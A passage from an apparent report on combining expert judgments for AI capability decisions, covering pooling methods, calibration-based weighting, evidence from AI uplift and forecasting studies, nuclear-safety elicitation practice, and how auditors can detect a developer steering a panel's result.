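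Suppose the experts give these quantiles for the number of hours that staff would have needed without AI:

| Expert | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 150 | 225 |
| B | 105 | 115 | 130 |
| C | 110 | 160 | 250 |

With equal weights, the averaged quantiles are 107, 142 and 202 hours. Since 200 hours is just below the averaged 95% quantile, the chance of a factor of two or more is about 6%, compared with 17% from the linear pool. If the analyst leaves B out and uses the performance weights, the two methods give nearly the same result, 27% and 26%, because A and C roughly agree.

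The spread of a quantile average doesn't reflect how far apart the experts' estimates are. Cooke shows that the variance of an equally weighted linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. The variance of a quantile average is never more than the average of the experts' variances. Suppose two experts have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 10 hours, one centred on 120 hours and the other on 220. The linear pool has a standard deviation of 51 hours, and the quantile average has a standard deviation of 10.

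Cooke then tested both methods on the 49 studies. Equally weighted quantile averages had calibration scores below 0.05 in 28 studies, compared with 2 for equally weighted linear pools and 3 for performance-weighted ones. Cooke still recommends quantile averaging for interpolation, such as estimating how widely a pollutant has spread at 15 kilometres from estimates at 10 and 20.

There is also a good case for averaging quantiles instead of probabilities. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, point out that the two methods give the same mean but the quantile average is narrower. The quantile average also did better on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that the linear pool, which averages probabilities, is too wide when the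 individual forecasts are well calibrated, and proposes a compromise between the two methods. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) adds that the pool becomes more underconfident as disagreement among forecasters grows.

So the better method depends on how well calibrated the experts are. A linear pool exaggerates the uncertainty if their ranges are about right, but its extra width partly corrects the error if their ranges are too narrow, as they were for most of the 530 experts. A developer deciding about a dangerous capability also has more to lose from a range that is too narrow than from one that is too wide. The developer should therefore use the linear pool unless calibration questions show that the panel is unusually well calibrated.

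### What to fix before anyone answers

Hanea and Nane describe the Classical Model as a form of "rational consensus", in which everyone commits to the method of combining answers before seeing the result. The experts don't have to agree on the answer, only on how to calculate it. For the commitment to mean anything, the analyst should write down and date the following before the first expert answers:

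- the calibration questions, the source of each true answer, and what happens if an expert skips a question or a true answer turns out to be disputed
- the quantiles, the bin for an answer that equals one of them, and any reduction in N for related questions
- the extension of the interval for the information score, and whether the analyst measures it on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale
- the cut-off or the procedure for optimising it, and the fallback if nobody passes
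- whether the weights are the same for every question
- the method of averaging, and whether the final probability comes from the experts' quantiles or from their separate answers about 200 hours
- the pooled chance at which the developer will act

The list of calibration questions is probably the easiest item to abuse. Someone who knows the scores could find a plausible reason to drop two questions, and if there are only ten, that could change which experts pass the cut-off. An auditor should compare the dated list with the questions used in the final calculation.

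The analyst should still report what the other rules would have given. In the example, readers should see both 17% and 26%, and be told that B's poor calibration accounts for the gap. If the developer promised to use performance weighting, it has to act on the 26%, even if it finds B's estimate more convincing.

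## Whether weighting improves the answer, and what AI experts could be tested on

In the invented example, performance weighting raised the pooled chance from 17% to 26%, past the 20% at which the developer had promised to act. Relying on the 26% makes sense only if experts who do well on calibration questions also do better on the target question. Weighting has usually helped in past panels, though mostly by narrowing the pooled range. Whether it can help with AI depends on finding suitable calibration questions.

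### The first 45 panels

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 panels on subjects from nuclear accidents and volcanoes to office rents. It compared the performance-weighted pool, the equally weighted pool and the best single expert, multiplying each one's calibration score by its information score. The performance-weighted pool scored higher than both alternatives in 27 panels. In 15 others it gave all the weight to the best expert, so the two tied. The best expert scored highest in two panels and the equally weighted pool in one.

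But the same questions determined both the weights and the scores. An expert who is lucky on ten questions gets a large weight, and the pool then scores well on those ten. The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised this objection and tried a fairer test on 14 of the panels. He left out one question at a time, set the weights with the rest, and checked the pool against the answer to the omitted question, as Colson and Cooke (2017) describe in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Performance weighting did better in 9 of the 14, which could easily be chance.

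Clemen's test was biased against weighting, though, because leaving out a question shifts weight towards the experts who judged it badly. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin comes up heads five times in ten. The two did equally well and deserve equal weight. If the test leaves out one of the tails, the expert who expected heads looks four times as good and gets 80% of the weight. The pool then puts the chance of the missing tail at only 32%.

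### Testing the weights on new questions

A better test holds back several questions at once. In a study with ten questions, the analyst sets the weights using eight, scores the weighted pool on the other two, and repeats this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Dividing the average score by the average for equal weighting shows which method did better on questions not used to set the weights.

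Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. Performance weighting did better in 26 of them. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be about 1 in 1,000. The typical ratio was 1.44, compared with 3.36 when the same questions were used both to set the weights and to score the results, so most of the apparent advantage disappeared. The ratio varied a lot between studies. It was about 7.5 in a study of flight crew errors and 0.44 in one on surgical procedures. It tended to be higher when the panel's best expert was well calibrated, and the number of experts made no clear difference.

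*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42 of them.

The gain from performance weighting comes from narrower ranges. On new questions in the 33 studies, the performance-weighted pools had about three quarters of the calibration score of the equally weighted pools and about twice the information. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, since the calibration scores of experts on the same panel often differ by a factor of thousands. Their view is reasonable, because the average calibration scores in the larger set of 49 studies were 0.43 with performance weighting and 0.54 with equal weighting, neither of which indicates a problem. But a developer that mainly fears missing a dangerous capability may not want narrower ranges if the true value falls outside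 them slightly more often.

The test also has a weakness that favours performance weighting. Two questions are hardly enough to show that a range is too narrow, so a narrower pool gains information at little risk to its calibration score. Colson and Cooke reply correctly that both methods face the same weak test, but only performance weighting benefits from it, because its ranges are narrower. When they set the weights with 20 to 40% of the questions and tested on the rest, performance weighting won in only 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which could be chance. They attribute this to having too few questions to tell good experts from bad ones. Both effects probably contribute, and they are hard to separate.

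Cooke and colleagues therefore ran a test that involves no pooling. They shuffled the answers within each panel, so that a made-up expert might get one panelist's answer to the first question and another's answer to the second. If real experts differed only by luck, the shuffled panels should look much like the real ones. The researchers made 1,000 shuffled versions of each panel. By luck alone, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that the differences are only noise in about a fifth of panels.

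Some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least within one set of questions, but they may not be better on a target question of another kind.

### Whether the effort pays

The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is difficult to build a reliable and valid test of what an expert knows. The shuffling result partly answers this objection, since it shows that the scores measure something stable, but that may not be knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows little but gives honest, wide ranges can outscore an overconfident specialist.

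Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, added performance weighting to an IDEA study of the Great Barrier Reef, with 58 experts in eight groups and 13 questions. The typical group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.60 with the best version of performance weighting. Calibration was the same, so the whole gain came from information. The same 13 questions were used to set the weights and score the results, so even this modest gain is probably overstated. Hemming and colleagues warn that improvement is not guaranteed and leave decision-makers to judge whether it is worth the extra time. Calleo also found little or no gain from the optimised cut-off.

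Calibration questions are useful even if a developer ends up using equal weights, because they can show that a whole panel is overconfident. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the equally weighted pool is acceptably calibrated, which can't be checked without calibration questions. One panel they describe, on how radioactive material moves through soil, failed this check, with every expert and every pooled answer scoring about 0.0001 on calibration. Without the calibration questions, the people who commissioned the study would have received an average that looked normal.

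### Whether to average at all

Some researchers think analysts should often show disagreement instead of averaging it. David Keith, writing about climate change in 1996, pointed out that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. Granger Morgan, who has run many expert studies for public policy, has argued that when experts disagree because they have different ideas of how the world works, analysts should work through the decision separately with each expert's answers to see whether the decision changes.

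Suppose half of a panel thinks language models can teach laboratory skills and puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 40%, while the other half thinks such skills come only with practice and puts it at 2%. The average is 21%, which nobody on the panel believes. If three more people from the second camp had accepted the invitation, the average would have been lower without any new evidence about the model.

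The reply is that a developer still has to decide whether to release the model. If the analyst doesn't combine the answers, an executive will do it privately, and an auditor will have nothing to check. Cooke and Goossens add that the right way to combine answers depends on the study's purpose. A study can aim to describe the range of views in a field, to give each interest group its share of influence, or to get everyone to commit to a scoring rule before seeing the result. These aims can lead to very different weights. Cooke and Goossens quote American guidance on earthquake hazard that would allow an analyst who wants to represent the wider community to give a lone dissenter on a panel of five a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. A developer could easily misuse that discretion.

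Publishing the individual answers alongside the pooled one addresses most of Morgan's and Keith's concerns. In the invented example, A's 20% and C's 30% would each lead the developer to act, while B's 1% would not. Readers who see the individual answers can tell that the decision depends on whether B is right, which they could not learn from a pooled answer of 17% or 26%.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

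Cooke and Goossens argue that any problem suited to expert judgment comes with calibration questions, because people can have real expertise only where related measurements exist, and the analyst can ask about those. If there are none, they say, the analyst should give up performance weighting and settle for one of the other two aims. AI risk has some related measurements, and researchers have already compared experts' predictions with a few of them.

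In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices in each group would complete three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report these predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

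| Median forecast | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Parry and colleagues also ranked everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and no virologist placed in the top 15. This supports Burgman's finding that a person's standing in their field is a poor guide to their accuracy. It does not prove that virologists are bad judges in general, because the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

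The virologists' errors also look different when judged by uplift, which is what capability thresholds usually concern. Their median forecasts imply that models would raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, or by a third. The superforecasters' medians imply a rise of 8 points, or a doubling. Medians give only a rough idea of what individuals thought. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate novices in general, perhaps because the work seems easy to virologists. An analyst who scored the panel on success rates alone could give little weight to people whose view of the model's effect was no worse than anyone else's.

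The true effect of the models is uncertain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that only 4 of 77 people with models and 5 of 76 without them completed the core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate. They may have helped people grow cells. Among those who stayed for the full eight weeks, 80% of people with models succeeded at this, compared with 63% of those without. A calibration question should therefore ask for the observed count, which is known, rather than the true effect.

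Another trial from the same period had a very different outcome. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices answering biology questions and writing code at a computer were about 5% accurate without language models and over 17% accurate with them. An expert who believes that models help a great deal would do well on a question about this trial and badly on one about the laboratory trial, so the choice of trial could determine which experts get more weight.

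### How much faster AI makes people

The invented developer's question about hours saved is similar to one that METR studied in a trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning specialists a 38% cut.

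In terms of the developer's question, work that took 100 hours with AI would have taken about 84 hours without it. The programmers' estimate after the trial comes to 125 hours and the economists' prediction to 164, so both groups were wrong about the direction of the effect. Expert A, the research engineer, is in much the same position as the programmers, and Expert B is an economist who studies this effect.

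The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is very weak evidence about current models. The trial is still informative about people's judgment, because the participants could not tell whether AI had made them faster, even though they had just done the work.

METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools and estimated in February that AI had cut task times by 18% for returning programmers and by 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason. An analyst who used this trial for a calibration question would have had to decide what to do about a "true" answer that METR doesn't trust.

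In the spring, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff corrected for the overestimates in the earlier trial, but they may also have overcorrected or have work that AI helps with less. If the first explanation is right, feedback on calibration questions could improve a panel's later answers as well as its weights. METR also recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers instead of the people using the tools. That seems sensible, although the economists did worse than the programmers in the trial.

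### Resolved forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI test scores have often been wrong in the other direction, by being too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The AI experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. On three other AI tests, the superforecasters again gave a lower probability than the experts did to the high scores that models achieved.

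In another comparison, AI experts did worse than forecasters. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests in contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021, and AI experts underestimated it even more. Neither group is reliably better, so an analyst can't choose weights by profession and has to test individuals.

More recent forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the top score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a set of machine learning research tasks. But they expected a top score of 62% on a cybersecurity test where the best model scored 82%, and they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI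 would raise its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

That last question would be a poor choice for a calibration set. Its answer was itself a judgment about capability, so an expert who works for the developer might know it in advance or even influence it. Test scores are more objective, but they tend to rise together. In the 2022 forecasts, both groups thought the outcome unlikely on all four AI tests, so those four questions provide little more evidence about each forecaster than one would.

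It is useful to score a simple rule alongside the experts. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many of the quantities changed slowly. If Expert C can't beat such a formula on the calibration questions, readers should know that before C gets 62% of the weight.

### Do the scores carry over to catastrophes?

A serious objection to this approach is that accuracy on questions that resolve soon may not carry over to rare disasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a related point about predicting human-level AI, where experts necessarily have no track record. Experts also have no track record of predicting AI-assisted pandemics.

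The available data do little to answer the objection. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. In the laboratory study, the median forecast of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, and the median among the 15 most accurate forecasters was 0.18%. But the middle half of those 15 forecasts ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%, so the most accurate forecasters differed from one another far more than their median differed from the overall median.

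These results show that weighting by short-term accuracy would barely have changed the pooled risk, and that good short-term forecasters have not converged on an answer. Short-term accuracy may still carry over to the long-term questions, but this can't be checked because nobody knows the right answers to them.

Asking about other rare events wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. That outcome had a probability of 37% under the first expert's estimates and 90% under the second's. The 100 results would therefore favour the second expert by only about 2.5 to 1, although the two experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten.

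The objection is less serious for a capability call, which is a judgment about what a model can do, not about whether a catastrophe will follow. Whether novices with a model can complete a harmless laboratory procedure is close to what the trials measured. The remaining gap resembles one in a Dutch study of flood defences reviewed by Cooke and Goossens. The experts answered calibration questions about water levels around 2 metres above normal, but the target questions concerned levels above 3.5 metres. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but someone who understands ordinary high water may misjudge an extreme flood.

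For a longer chain of events, the analyst can use performance weights for the steps that resemble something measurable and equal weights for the rest. A group's decision to use a weapon probably calls for equal weights. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite Morgan's warning that there may be no experts at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour.

### Where the questions could come from

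Trivia is a poor test of experts, because people's scores on almanac questions don't predict how well they do in their own field. Hemming and colleagues recommend questions that draw on the same knowledge as the target question, have the same format, and are neither easy to guess nor far too hard. They prefer predictions to questions about the past, and want at least two people who know the field to review the questions.

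Questions that look relevant can still fail to measure expertise. In a study of space debris, Cooke and Goossens asked how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in each of various past years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random, so the scores were a poor measure of what the experts did know. A trial run with one specialist might have revealed this problem.

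AI developers have several possible sources:

- **Finished trials that nobody has published.** The Active Site study supplied 12 scorable questions while its results were still secret. Experts who have since read about it can't answer them fairly, so each trial works only once.
- **Unpublished test results.** An outside evaluator could ask how an earlier model scored on a private test. Someone should check which panelists had access to the results, and drop the question if any of them did.
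- **Small experiments inside the company.** The invented developer could pick 20 of its 200 research tasks at random and have staff do them without AI. It would have to stop people from swapping out the tasks they dislike, which METR could not do with volunteers.
- **Repeats of old trials with new models.** After seeing the first result, the Forecasting Research Institute's participants predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.
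- **Test scores due in the next few months.** These are plentiful and cheap, but the answers may arrive after the decision. They are most useful for a standing panel whose scores build up over time.

Cooke and colleagues note that once an analyst has described an experiment that would answer a target question but is impractical to run, experts can often think of a similar one that someone has done but not published. In a recent study of ice sheets, agreeing on the best questions took longer than coming up with them.

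That agreement matters even more for AI, because the choice of questions can favour one side. Questions based only on test scores from the past few years would reward people who expect rapid progress, such as Expert C, while questions based only on METR's first trial and the virus trial would reward sceptics such as Expert B. Either set could look reasonable to an outsider. The developer should include questions about both computer-based and physical work, and have people on both sides of the argument approve the list before anyone sees the experts' scores. An auditor can then recalculate the weights, leaving out each type of question in turn, to see whether the decision changes.

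## Writing the record and having it reviewed: practice in nuclear safety

Since the 1970s, nuclear regulators have relied on experts to estimate the chances of accidents and earthquakes that are too rare to measure. Outside reviewers found serious faults in several early studies, and regulators responded with rules about what a study must record and who may check it. An AI developer could apply most of these rules, with little change, to judgments about what a model can do.

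### From WASH-1400 to a nine-step procedure

Norman Rasmussen's team documented its expert assessments in WASH-1400, a 1975 study of two nuclear reactor plants, but critics found the study hard to check. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the study had understated its uncertainties and that its calculations were difficult to follow. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. Besides publishing every step, a record needs to let readers trace any given number from an expert's answer to the conclusion.

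In the late 1980s the NRC updated the study for five plants in the report NUREG-1150 and used a formal protocol to question experts where there were few or no operating data. Kotra and colleagues write that peer reviews of the first draft led the NRC to make this protocol stricter and divide it into nine steps.

Two studies of earthquake hazard in the eastern United States got significantly different results from essentially the same data. Both used experts to estimate the hazard, meaning how often to expect shaking of a given strength. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 reactor sites, and the Electric Power Research Institute, funded by the power companies, studied 56 of them. Reviewers concluded that the results differed mainly because of how each study had combined its experts' answers, and Livermore later questioned its experts again. Someone who read only one of the studies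 would have had no reason to suspect that the method of averaging mattered so much.

The NRC's 1996 position on expert elicitation, NUREG-1563, drew on this experience. Kotra and colleagues wrote it for the planned waste store at Yucca Mountain. Its nine steps are to define the objective, choose the experts, break up the problem, assemble the evidence, train the experts, question them, show them the results, combine their answers, and document everything. The documentation must separate what each expert said from the analyst's later changes, such as smoothing a curve or filling in missing values. When experts disagree widely, they should comment on each other's views, and the analyst should show whether the disagreement would affect the design.

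Kotra and colleagues also wanted a written reason for asking experts at all. The NRC had criticised the Department of Energy for relying on elicitation where it should have collected data. An AI developer would deserve the same criticism if it polled its staff on whether a model could do a task when it could have tested the model on that task.

NUREG-1563, by Kotra and colleagues, states that a good process cannot guarantee that the regulator will accept the conclusions, but a flawed one will cast serious doubt on them.

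### The SSHAC process

The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute jointly sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which released its results in late 1995. Kotra and colleagues drew on those results in NUREG-1563, and the NRC published the committee's guidelines in 1997. The guidelines describe four levels of study. At Level 1, a small team reviews the published evidence and builds a model. At Level 2, the team also contacts researchers who have relevant data or opposing views. At Level 3, the team brings these researchers together in workshops to argue their cases. At Level 4, several experts or teams each build their own model, and a technical facilitator-integrator guides them and combines the results. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) is the current version.

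The process separates roles that one person often combines in ordinary scientific debate. A proponent argues for a particular theory, a resource expert supplies data, and an evaluator weighs all the theories, including any the evaluator has defended elsewhere. The sponsor pays but does not decide what the evaluators conclude. Switching roles is difficult. The Swiss nuclear safety regulator, ENSI (2015), reviewed a Level 4 study and observed that experts at some workshops mostly kept to their own views and seemed hesitant to represent anyone else's.

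Peer reviewers watch the work as it happens. SSHAC called it a "gamble" to leave the review until the end, because a serious fault found then may mean redoing most of the study.

The aim is to represent the centre, body and range of expert views, meaning the best estimate, the bulk of reasonable opinion, and the extremes that experts can still defend. The 1997 guidelines attributed these views to the "informed technical community". By this they meant the views scientists would hold if they had all gone through the same evaluation, but many readers thought it meant polling experts. In 2012 the NRC published further guidelines, based on lessons from completed studies, which proposed the phrase "technically defensible interpretations" instead.

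The two phrases could lead to different weights for a minority view on AI. If one researcher in twenty thinks a model can replace skilled laboratory staff, a poll gives that view 5% of the weight. Evaluators looking for defensible interpretations might give it half the weight or none, depending on the evidence. Because they have more power than people running a poll, they should record why they rejected a view.

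### PEGASOS and the dispute after it

In June 1999 the Swiss regulator required the operators of the country's four nuclear sites to reassess their earthquake hazard at Level 4. The resulting project, PEGASOS, had 21 experts. Four teams of three modelled where earthquakes start and how large they can be, five experts modelled how shaking travels through rock, and four modelled the soil under the plants. The project held 13 workshops and 17 elicitation meetings between 2001 and 2004, according to *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants* (Renault, 2014), an account from the operators' association swissnuclear. The regulator's reviewers followed the project throughout.

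ENSI's *PEGASOS* reports that the regulator gave a mainly positive verdict and used the results to improve the plants' earthquake safety. But the regulator also noted a substantial spread in the hazard estimates and suggested refinements that might reduce it.

Klügel (2005), writing from inside the industry, was harsher. In *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method*, he argued that the procedure lets uncertainties accumulate without limit, so it may greatly overestimate the hazard in seismically quiet regions such as Switzerland. He reported that the preliminary results had failed all of his benchmark tests. Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005) replied in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* that these were separate hazard calculations based on different and often questionable assumptions, not tests.

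Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Klügel worked at the Gösgen nuclear plant, as his lecture *Case Studies in Switzerland* (2005) shows, and leaders of PEGASOS helped write the reply. The two sides had no agreed way to settle it, because SSHAC studies do not normally score experts on calibration questions. Musson and colleagues complained that Klügel's criticism had appeared before the PEGASOS report was public, which made the criticism hard for other scientists to judge.

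Renault reports that earthquakes recorded after 2004 exceeded the study's limits on the strongest possible shaking, even though the 21 specialists who set them had years to prepare. Replacing those limits made no significant difference to the calculated hazard.

### A review that the project did not act on

In 2008 the operators started a follow-up, the PEGASOS Refinement Project, with 25 key experts. They wanted results that would be "stable and have high longevity" (swissnuclear, 2024). Six of the regulator's nine comments on the first study concerned the earthquake sources or their links to other parts of the study. The operators nevertheless put most of their effort into rock and soil. They asked the source teams only to update their models for a new earthquake catalogue, and the managers expected this update to make little difference.

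Four reviewers working for ENSI attended the workshops as silent observers and gave their comments to the managers afterwards, with no experts present. They made 396 comments. By 2009 it was clear that the source teams' figures for the largest possible earthquake mattered more than the managers had assumed, and ENSI wrote that the project should decide whether to question those teams again. In 2011 it recommended questioning them. The managers extended the existing work by several months but refused to repeat it in full.

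The source teams finished in 2011. At a meeting in May 2013, the managers showed them, for the first time in the project, how many earthquakes of each size their combined assumptions implied. The teams had no chance to revise their models afterwards. The project's average hazard was generally lower than in 2004, and much of the reduction seemed to come from the source models, the part with the weakest elicitation.

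ENSI was also troubled by how little the teams agreed. For the area around the Leibstadt plant, two teams put over 90% of the weight on a maximum magnitude below 6.1, while another team's estimates started at 6. ENSI thought better feedback would have produced more overlap, though it did not expect the teams to match. In April 2015 it rejected the source models, and with them the project's hazard results, but accepted the work on rock and soil.

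The project's leaders objected strongly. In *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP*, Abrahamson and Coppersmith (2015) listed meetings from September 2008 onwards at which the source teams had discussed the new catalogue. They accused the reviewers of not following the project closely and of overstepping their role, which they said was to judge whether the experts had justified their models rather than to propose other models. They also defended the disagreement between teams, because one purpose of Level 4 is to show how much the result depends on which team one asks.

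ENSI and the project's leaders disagreed partly about which guidelines applied. ENSI used the 1997 version, as Swiss rules required, and expected each team to represent the views of the whole community. The project's leaders relied on the 2012 version and considered that expectation a misunderstanding. Both positions have some support, and the two sides should have settled this when the 2012 version appeared. ENSI has the better argument about the missing feedback. The teams had seen extensive tests of how their choices affected the hazard, as ENSI acknowledged, but experts should also see what their separate answers imply when combined, while they can still change them.

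ENSI replaced the rejected part with models from the Swiss Seismological Service, creating a hybrid of the two studies. ENSI's *Updated seismic hazard assumptions require new safety cases to be drawn up* explains that the hybrid mostly gave a higher hazard than either the refinement project or the Service's own study. The operators complained that the hybrid did not itself meet Level 4, and asked ENSI to use their own results or suspend the Level 4 rule. ENSI (2016) refused both requests, citing American guidance that following the process does not guarantee acceptance. The complaint is partly justified, because ENSI combined parts of the two studies after the elicitation was over.

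The operators then had to prove again that their plants were safe. ENSI's *Leibstadt and Beznau nuclear power plants can withstand infrequent severe earthquakes* (2024) reports that both plants would keep radiation within the legal limits even after an earthquake expected once in 10,000 years. That settles whether the plants are safe under the new assumptions, but nobody can yet say which hazard estimate was closest to the truth.

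For AI developers, the main lesson is that reviewers can watch the work and still fail to improve it. ENSI raised the problem four years before the project ended, but the managers were free to disagree and carry on. A developer could prevent this by requiring the facilitator to answer each serious comment in writing, to the reviewer's satisfaction, before the next stage begins.

### What to record for a capability call

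The specimen below applies these lessons to the invented panel. The dates and first-round estimates are also invented.

| Item | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | 15 June: stronger safeguards if the pooled chance of a factor of two or more reaches 20%. The head of safety decides. |
| Reason for asking experts | Time records show hours worked with AI, but not the hours the same tasks would take without it. A trial of 20 tasks without AI will finish only in December. |
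| Question | 1 October, final wording: "For every 100 working hours that staff spent on these 200 tasks with AI, how many would they have needed without any AI model?" Two drafts and the pilot comments attached. |
| Panel | Five invitations. A, B and C accepted; two people declined for lack of time. Four others considered, with reasons for not inviting them. The developer chose A; an outside body chose B and C. |
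| Interests | 2 October: A is an employee and owns shares. B has none. C's employer campaigns for AI regulation. |
| Evidence and access | Same task list and time records for everyone. A uses the model daily, C had a month with it, B two days. |
| Calibration questions | 1 October: list of ten, with sources for the answers. All ten used. Scores: A 0.83, B 0.0018, C 0.68. |
| First estimates | 8 October, chance of 200 hours or more: A 30%, B 1%, C 30%. Reasons attached. |
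| Discussion | 12 October: recording and feedback sheet attached. B argued that staff spend much of the time they save checking the model's work. None of A's managers attended. |
| Final estimates | 13 October, quantiles in hours and chance of 200 or more: A 105, 150, 225 and 20%; B 105, 115, 130 and 1%; C 110, 160, 250 and 30%. A had forgotten the time spent checking. |
| Calculation | Cut-off 0.05, weights 0.38, 0 and 0.62, linear pool: 26%. Equal weights: 17%. Without A 30%, without B 26%, without C 20%. |
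| Review | 9 October: the reviewer asked whether the time records include night work. 10 October: the facilitator confirmed that they do. |
| Decision | 16 October: the head of safety applied the stronger safeguards. B's reasons for disagreeing attached. |
| Reason to reopen | A new version of the model, or the result of the December trial. |

An auditor can test the record by picking one number, such as C's 30%, and following it to the decision. The auditor should be able to find C's reasons, the 0.62 weight, the calibration score behind that weight, and the contribution to the 26%. If the auditor has to ask the analyst how one step leads to the next, the record has the same fault as WASH-1400.

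The pooled chance was above 20% before and after the discussion. But with equal weights, it would have fallen from just over 20% to 17%, and A's change of mind would have reversed the decision.

Someone other than the analyst should also repeat the calculation. ENSI asked the Swiss refinement project to have its results checked with different software, but the project declined, saying this was not standard practice. ENSI noted that American studies had consistently been checked independently since the 1980s. The Swiss calculations required specialised software, but anyone with a spreadsheet could check the arithmetic for three experts in an afternoon.

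The last row follows from a rule in NUREG-1563. If new information could have changed the experts' answers, the applicant must re-examine the elicitation and describe how it updated the results. This rule matters even more for judgments about AI capabilities, because AI models change much faster than the geology of Nevada.

### How an auditor can spot a steered result

A developer can influence the outcome without changing anyone's estimate. Signs of such influence usually have innocent explanations too, so an auditor should treat them as reasons to ask questions.

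The developer can give an outsider a hash of the question file before the experts see it, to guard against questions being rewritten after the answers arrive. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even a comma produces a different code. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, so this also works for secret questions. The outsider should log every hash, because otherwise the developer could submit ten versions and later produce the most convenient one. If there is no hash, the auditor can ask the experts for the copies they received. The experts' written reasons may also reveal a change. If all three experts discuss the time spent checking the model's work but the published question excludes that time, someone probably edited the question later.

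Simple arithmetic can help detect a panel chosen for its members' views. Suppose 15 of 30 suitable candidates had publicly said that AI was speeding up research a great deal, and none of them is on the panel of eight. A random draw would produce such a panel about once in 900 tries. Developers do not choose panels at random, and the missing candidates may all work for competitors, but the developer should have to explain their absence. The auditor should also check who left between rounds. If the three people with the highest first estimates dropped out, the average will fall even if nobody changed their mind.

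Convenient calibration questions are harder to spot, because each one may look reasonable. Someone who can drop any two of twelve questions after seeing the scores has 66 sets of ten to choose from. A good safeguard is to have people on both sides of the argument approve 30 questions, then have an outsider draw ten at random. If the developer has already chosen the list, the auditor can ask who knew the true answers when it was chosen.

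Pressure between rounds may appear as many changes in the same direction. If eight experts change their estimates independently, and each is equally likely to move up or down, at least seven will move down only about 3.5% of the time. But a good argument would also move most people the same way, so the auditor needs to read the experts' reasons. Unexplained changes are more suspicious, especially if they come mainly from employees. The auditor should interview a few experts without the developer present and ask whether anyone contacted them between rounds. ENSI kept its own reviewers from influencing the Swiss experts and discouraged other observers from doing so. A developer should apply at least as strict a rule to the executives responsible for the release.

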